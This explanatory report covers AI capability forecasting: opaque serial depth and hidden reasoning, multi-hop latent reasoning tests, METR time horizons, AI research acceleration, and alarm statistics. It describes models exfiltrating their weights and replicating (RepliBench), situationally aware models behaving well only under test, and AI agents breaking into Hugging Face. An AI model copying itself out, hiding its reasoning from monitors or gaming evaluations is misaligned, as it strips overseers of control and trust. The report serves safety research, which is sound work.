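The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons instead of four, the depth would be only 25, because each sum would take ten rounds instead of two. Depth therefore depends far more on the number of layers than on their width.

Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so it doesn't depend on what programmers call a layer. Without the size limit, a giant table of every possible input and its answer would make any network look shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large model in practice, but any such circuit gives an upper bound on the depth.

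For a language model, the researchers then mark the readable points, normally the prompt and every token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the longest path from one readable point to the next. A transformer writes a token at the end of each pass, so its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, however long its chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each can read:

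| Model | Layers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only eight steps.

### How depth grows with the architecture

Some designs raise the bound much faster. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width of the network and R is the number of reasoning steps. The example uses L = 32, D = 4,096, R = 1,000 and a text of 65,536 tokens. It leaves out constant factors, so only the rough ratios are meaningful.

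| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L · (log T + log D) | 896 |
| Recurrent layers instead of attention | (L + T) · log D | about 790,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in unreadable vectors | L · R · (log T + log D) | 896,000 |
| Model with a lasting, unreadable memory | No bound from L, T and D | – |

A recurrent layer adds a sequential step for every token because each update starts from the result of the previous one. A model that reasons in vectors feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. If it also had a lasting memory, it could store an unreadable result, build on it in a later conversation and store the new result, so the chain of reasoning would have no fixed end.

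The recurrent formula overstates the depth of most hybrid models now in use. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer can also evaluate the layers in Mamba and DeltaNet models in parallel, with only a modest increase in depth. The layers' updates are linear, so the computer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs. This linearity makes the layers fast to train, but it also limits how much sequential work they add.

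Looping is simpler to account for because a model that runs all its layers k times before each token has about k times the depth. Nanbeige4.2-3B uses its blocks twice, so it is about twice as deep.

Without such changes, depth grows slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that in open models it has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that number grows as the square root of training compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and doubles every three to four years. A switch to 1,000 steps of unreadable reasoning would multiply depth by 1,000, as much as about 34 years of growth at that rate.

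### Which steps count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points the researchers mark as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at that point, and whether training pushed that content to resemble human writing. Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter, more mechanical rule. A point counts as readable if the model learned from human material to produce text there, and if developers haven't since added new symbols or made the text stand for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the classification, even if it makes the text hard to follow. Ignoring that effect is a weakness, but it lets a developer apply the rule before training.

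The two groups disagree about some designs, such as one that feeds a model a weighted mixture of likely words instead of a single word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the mixture as readable because training hasn't changed, while Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never saw mixtures in training.

DiffusionGemma, a model Google has released, shows how much can depend on this decision. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing the draft text and a set of vectors from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable, 28.6 times the bound for the ordinary Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If the states are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound.

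Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. When they reduced each vector to its eight most probable tokens, the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% also worked, and most of those tokens were guesses at the final word or a nearby one. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep. They doubt that methods for interpreting internal states can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect these methods to work less well on larger models.

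### Why an upper bound isn't a measure of ability

Even for an ordinary transformer, the bound depends on how it is calculated. For Gemma 3 1B, a calculation by hand gives 4,490, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts, gives 5,728. Sheffield and colleagues lowered the bound to 1,954 by allowing a gate to apply any function to two 32-bit values and merging operations wherever they could.

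Comparisons between models can mislead as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a calculated depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had 28 layers instead of 48, and they evaluated it on 512 tokens instead of about 128,000. Engels and colleagues' figures for Gemma 4 show the opposite order, with a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter model.

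Some depth is also useless for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 sequential steps. These steps use no learned parameters, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high score as a flaw in their definition of depth.

### The two-hop test

Researchers often measure how much sequential reasoning a model does in a single pass with two-hop questions, in which the second step depends on the answer to the first. For example, to answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing down the 86.

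Allen-Zhu's version may be the simplest. The prompt gives three people's birth years, in sentences such as "Ann was born in 1987", and then matches three more people to those years, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then has to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. Random guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

None of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on at least 1 trillion tokens, reliably did better than that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage. Hybrid models didn't solve the problem either. When the prompt stated the year directly, every model got at least 99% right at the same length, so the difficulty was the second step.

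Lack of depth can't explain this. The largest transformers had 32 layers, which Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows is enough to track 64 updates exactly, and this task needs two lookups. Allen-Zhu had also found that transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at a synthetic task with several hops when the training data contained plenty of examples. Models apparently learn the skill very slowly from ordinary web text.

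Larger models have learned to do some sequential reasoning without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions about real facts and required models to answer immediately. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
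| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning could have been hidden. Progress wasn't steady, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 46% on two hops and from 34% to 18% on three. Filler gives the model more tokens to process in parallel. It nearly doubled accuracy on three hops even though it hardly lengthens the longest path through the network.

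Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt supplied a table of possible answers for each step and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 handled two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. Having to recall facts in sequence also matters, since models were better at adding up several separate facts, which they can recall in parallel, than at following a chain of the same number.

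These tests have led to at least one forecast with a deadline. In January 2023, Leo Gao suggested, with a deadline of 2026, that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of his test questions was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. On a harder question, which required converting such a sum into the name of an element, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and Opus 4.5 was never right. Greenblatt judged the forecast wrong. Gao had correctly identified a weakness of the models of 2023, but he couldn't infer from it how long the weakness would last.

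Test scores can also overstate how well a model reasons without written steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Invented facts avoid this problem. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on such facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was real.

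### Why models that know both facts fail to combine them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this failure in an eight-layer transformer trained on 40,000 invented facts. The training data also included many two-hop combinations, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any of them. The model learned these held-back facts only on their own. The researchers then tested it on new combinations:

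| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | 100% | 100% |
| Held back | Used in combinations | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Used in combinations | Held back | Near chance | 97% |
| Held back | Held back | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model failed whenever the second fact was one of the held-back facts. For a question about a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only passed it on to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers found the intermediate result and the upper layers had to look up the second fact, which they had learned to do only for facts that appeared in combinations during training.

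The looped version sends its input through four layers twice, so the second pass can reuse the lookup that the first has learned. This made the model much better at combining facts without making it deeper than an eight-layer model that runs once. A forecaster who compared only depths would have expected no difference. The looped design helped less on natural-language facts, where a Llama-style model scored 74% when only the second fact was held back and 62% when both were.

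Models trained on ordinary text are less tidy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that chain two to four real facts. Their counts allow us to work out how often each model answered the full question, given that it knew every fact in the chain:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 44% | 27% | 19% |
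| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

Every figure would be 100% if knowing the facts were enough. Liu and colleagues then looked for the intermediate answers inside the models. On four-fact questions that Llama 3 got right, they could read the final answer at the last word of the question from about layer 4 on average. The first intermediate answer appeared at the subject's name only around layer 6. If the model worked through the chain one fact at a time, the intermediate answer would appear first.

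They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely final answers, and that later attention layers pick out the one that fits. On this account, failures come from recalling the later facts too weakly or from not picking out the right one. They saw no such reversal on two-fact questions, so their results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. But the results mean that a forecaster can't work out how many facts a model can chain by dividing its number of layers by the number each fact needs.

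### What a forecaster gains from inspecting an architecture

Opaque serial depth can give an earlier warning than any test of a trained model, and earlier even than an internal precursor, which appears only once training is under way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator needs only the architecture and runs in a few seconds, so a developer can use it before paying for a training run.

The warning concerns only what is possible. A bound rules out unwritten computations that need more steps than it allows. Current bounds are in the thousands, while the best model in Greenblatt's tests managed three hops about a third of the time, so models seem to have plenty of room to improve without getting deeper. Scores on two-hop questions rose about sixfold between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Neither architecture is public, but among open models that write out their reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues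 found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. A warning triggered by a tenfold increase in depth would probably have missed the whole improvement.

According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth has therefore changed little since GPT-4, while general ability has risen enormously. But OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. Outsiders can't tell whether greater depth contributed to Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3.

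Such questions would be easier to settle if developers published their models' depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way. The ratio would reveal little about the design and cancel out much of the difference between methods of calculating depth.

A twofold rise would be hard to interpret because the bounds depend so much on method, but a rise of a hundredfold or more would be a clear sign that a developer had started to let models reason at length without writing. The developer could then test whether the model was learning to use the extra depth by giving each training checkpoint two-, three- and four-hop questions, with and without the intermediate answers. Nobody has published results like these for a large model, so we don't know how long the learning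 would take.

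## Dangerous capabilities: component tests against trend extrapolation

Of the four capabilities that recur in discussions of severe risk, cyberattack has the clearest link to known narrow limits, because finding a flaw in a program often takes binding and state tracking. Automated AI research needs the same operations when it involves code, but it also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and nobody has a mechanistic account of how a model does that. The link is weaker still for autonomous replication and for help with weapons. For example, a model giving technical advice has to combine facts, but it can usually do so in writing.

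The experts AISI interviewed mostly named broader obstacles, such as messy environments, unreliable answers and a lack of original insight. One concern closer to a narrow limit was that current models have no natural way to keep learning from experience after deployment. Some experts thought very general AI would be impossible without this ability. AISI suggests treating techniques that let a model adapt its own weights as a possible leading indicator, especially once they work outside laboratory demonstrations.

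For most dangerous capabilities, then, a forecaster has no mechanism to track. The forecaster can instead test the capability's parts without knowing how a model performs them, or extend a trend in general ability.

### RepliBench

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses component tests to measure autonomous replication. It divides the capability into obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the systems that hold them, starting the copy on other computers, and keeping it running there. It has 86 tasks in 20 families.

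Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. Given ten attempts at each task, it had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Ten attempts is generous, since a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The models could rent cloud computers, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. *RepliBench* concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating themselves yet, but that they might soon if they improved in these areas or had human help.

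Scoring the components separately is more informative than a single score for replication, which would have been close to zero. By the weakest-component argument, further progress at renting computers would hardly have changed the risk, while progress on identity checks could have changed it a lot. But identity checks are external to the model, and this obstacle could disappear because a company relaxed its rules or a person passed the check for the model. A forecaster can't predict either of these from the model's architecture. *RepliBench* therefore helps identify the bottleneck but gives little indication of when it will disappear.

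### Out-of-context reasoning

Out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention, is a proposed precursor that is closer to a mechanism. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues, who also described the reversal curse, suggested that situational awareness depends on it. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell whether it is being tested or deployed. A model with this ability could behave well only during tests.

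"Taken out of context" (Berglund et al., 2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always replies in German, without any examples of their replies. It then tested whether the models could answer as those chatbots. A model that answers in German has connected the description with its own behaviour. Similarly, a model that had read about a safety test might recognise the test and act accordingly. The models succeeded only when the training data included many rewordings of each description. Larger versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA did better than smaller ones.

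This test has some properties of a good indicator. It takes few resources to run, performance on it improves with scale, and there is reason to think situational awareness depends on the operation it tests. But a model can also learn about its situation from the prompt or from direct training on what it is. Situational awareness also has no clear date of arrival, so it is hard to say how much warning the test gave or would have given.

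### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, without dividing the task into operations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task.
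2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve can be written as

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and success is one half. (Ravulapalli and Chadha's formula for binding capacity has the same form, with pairs in place of minutes.) For a model with a horizon of two hours and b = 0.9, the curve gives:

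| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 87% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |
| 16 hours | 13% |

This model's 80% horizon would be about 26 minutes. Both horizons come from the same two numbers, h and b, so they aren't separate measurements. Getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve (METR, 2026).

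A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Predicting which group a particular two-hour task belongs to requires a theory of what makes the task hard, and component tests could add this kind of information.

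### How earlier extrapolations fared

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. It estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. AISI extended that trend to predict that models would complete month-long tasks by 2030.

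The trend then got steeper. According to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments that progress would speed up further, with horizons reaching eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached barely a quarter of that, so in this case extrapolating the trend was more accurate than arguing that it would break.

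In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

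METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was too low by September. At the new rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to about 86 by the end of December, so her revised guess may turn out slightly high.

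These numbers allow a rough test of the method. Astra came out about 210 days after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, the historical doubling time of 210 days gives a predicted horizon of 24 hours, and the 2025 doubling time of 135 days gives 35 hours. The result was about 40 hours, close to the forecast from the 2025 trend and well above the one from the historical trend, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

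*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, forecast that the fast growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. It calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so growth hadn't slowed by November.

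Small changes in the doubling rate have large effects on dates. A month of work is about 167 hours, just over two doublings beyond Astra. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that length in spring 2027, about three years before AISI's date.

### What the horizon leaves out

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. These shifts matter little for estimating how fast models are improving, but they matter more to a developer who plans to add safeguards at a particular horizon, such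 as 100 hours.

The test can also reward practice on particular kinds of task. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning tasks, which developers train for anyway.

Progress on tasks that a computer can mark may not carry over to other work. METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own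 work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The largest reported gap is in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam estimated 80% horizons on METR's scale from models' general benchmark scores and compared them with data on how well AI does research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 1, Naam's method gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data implied 12 minutes. Some of the gap may arise because employees can give an AI tasks that nobody could complete. But even a gap a quarter as large would make the horizon a poor guide to what a model can do in a real organisation.

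Results from both methods therefore may not transfer to dangerous capabilities. A narrow test measures an operation that the dangerous capability may not need, and a time horizon measures general ability on tasks cleaner than the ones that matter.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

Extrapolation assumes that the process producing new models stays roughly the same, and automated AI research would change it. METR looked for signs that this change had begun in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data.

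The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal models. Since October 2025, it has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

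Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be working. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, which let a developer get more out of the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Write g for the old growth rate of methods and c for that of compute. To double total progress, methods must grow x times as fast as before, where

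x·g + c = 2(g + c), so x = 2 + c/g

If methods previously contributed as much as compute, x is 3, and if they contributed twice as much, x is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so increasing output 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because earlier research had found that people answer similar questions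 inaccurately.

A leading indicator should predict this kind of acceleration, but forecasters mostly missed it, and no test of a narrow limit predicted it either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate. The acceleration became clear only afterwards, as did the faster growth that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived.

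### A retrospective test of state tracking

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a real break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Yet four frontier models released that September still scored no better than chance on StateBench's harder problems when the input was long.

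The break-in happened before models could pass the long, hard state-tracking problems, which is strong evidence that state tracking at that level of difficulty isn't necessary for breaking into a real system. A forecaster waiting for models to pass those problems would have had no warning. The most likely explanation, covered in the discussion of workarounds, is that an agent with tools can let a computer keep track of the state, or can do the job without following hundreds of changes at once.

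StateBench tested different models from the ones behind the agents, and an unreleased model could have been better at tracking than the September releases. The tested models also failed only after roughly 400 to 4,000 updates, and an attack might require following only a few dozen.

The choice of cutoff therefore decides whether state tracking looks like a good indicator. GPT-4o tracked three objects through ten swaps in 2024, so an alarm set at ten swaps would have gone off about two years before the break-in, while one set at 4,000 would still not have gone off. With hindsight, a forecaster could pick a cutoff between the two that gave an impressive lead time. The time horizon has the same weakness, since nobody said in advance how many hours would correspond to a real break-in.

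The limit might still restrict something harder, such as attacks on well-defended systems without being able to run code along the way. One event can show only that a condition wasn't necessary for that event.

### Why two rising curves prove so little

Suppose a forecaster has scores for five generations of models:

| Generation | Swaps tracked | Success at simulated attacks | Price of a coffee |
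|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1% | $3.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 4% | $3.20 |
| 3 | 40 | 15% | $3.30 |
| 4 | 150 | 35% | $3.60 |
| 5 | 400 | 60% | $3.90 |

The rank correlation between swaps and attacks is 1, the highest possible. If the order were random, the chance of a match this good would be one in 120. The correlation is still poor evidence that the two are related, because any two series that rise at every step have a rank correlation of 1, as coffee and attacks do.

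To be useful, an indicator has to predict deviations from the trend. Models that track more swaps than expected from their general ability should also turn out to be better at attacks than expected, preferably in the next generation.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, shows what such deviations look like. Amin compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for 34 models from 10 developers. The correlation was 0.72, and the best-fitting line was

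GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench, so the line predicts 87.9 on GPQA. It scored 91.3, about 3.4 points above the line. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation, was 13.1 points below it. The Opus result counts against a conclusion that a forecaster might have drawn from Sonnet alone, that Anthropic was giving up scientific reasoning for coding.

Deviations also depend on how the model is run. Letting GPT-5.4 use more computing power per question moved its deviation by 7.8 points, almost as much as the typical deviation of 8.2 across all models. Five later releases fell within the ranges Amin predicted for them, but those ranges extended 16.2 points either side of the prediction. For a model that scores 80 on SWE-bench, the range is about 71 to 104 on a test with a maximum of 100, so very few results could have fallen outside it.

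Few generations are available to learn from. Five generations give only four changes between generations, and with four pairs of numbers a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation between deviations were 0.5, which would be very useful to a forecaster, a researcher would need about 29 generations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At two a year, that would take more than 14 years, and training methods would have changed many times by then.

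Howe could avoid this problem within training runs by training dozens of small models that differed only in their random seeds. Researchers comparing model generations can add models from other developers, but these often share methods and data, so ten developers provide less than ten times the evidence of one. Old models also become unavailable, which is partly why METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 earlier models when it moved to its current set of tasks (METR, 2026).

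### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation will have some dangerous capability. An indicator gives an alarm in 80% of the cases where the capability is about to arrive and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. In 100 such situations, we would expect:

| | Capability arrives | Capability doesn't arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 27 | 35 |
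| No alarm | 2 | 63 | 65 |

Of the 35 alarms, 8 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability from 10% to about 23%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 3%. An alarm like this could justify more testing, but a developer probably wouldn't delay a model because of it.

A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability to 44% if the two indicators were independent. But two narrow tests may both go off because the new model is better at everything, in which case the second alarm adds almost no information. Lowering the false-alarm rate to about 9% would help more, because a single alarm would then raise the probability to 50%.

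Nobody knows these rates for any narrow limit, and a short record can't establish them. If an indicator gave three false alarms in ten generations without the capability, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even if the forecaster knew the 80% figure exactly, the probability after an alarm could then be anywhere from 12% to 57%. A developer might reasonably stop a training run at 57%, but would have learned almost nothing from the alarm if the probability were 12%.

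### What developers use as early warning now

Safety frameworks mostly rely on easier versions of the dangerous task, lower thresholds for the same capability, and measures of the overall pace of progress. The lower thresholds include Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's High level, described earlier. A model that reaches either already has part of the capability.

Karnofsky suggested deriving the easier tests from a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that a developer could run in practice. This connects each easier test to a specific danger, which many tests in 2024 did not do. Questions about chemistry and biology, for example, are far easier than guiding an amateur through a long laboratory procedure. Such questions were reassuring while models failed them but became less informative once models passed. Karnofsky also used some capabilities as warnings of others, leaving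 several kinds of automated research off his list because automated AI research would probably be an early sign of them.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research itself is a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the doubling is relative to the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Because expected progress counts, the threshold can in principle give warning before the acceleration occurs. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that it already had.

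METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed its early warning threshold. This warning may have come late, because METR published it on November 5, almost four months after July 15. A developer that needed four months to install new safeguards would have had to start before anyone outside the company knew there was a reason to.
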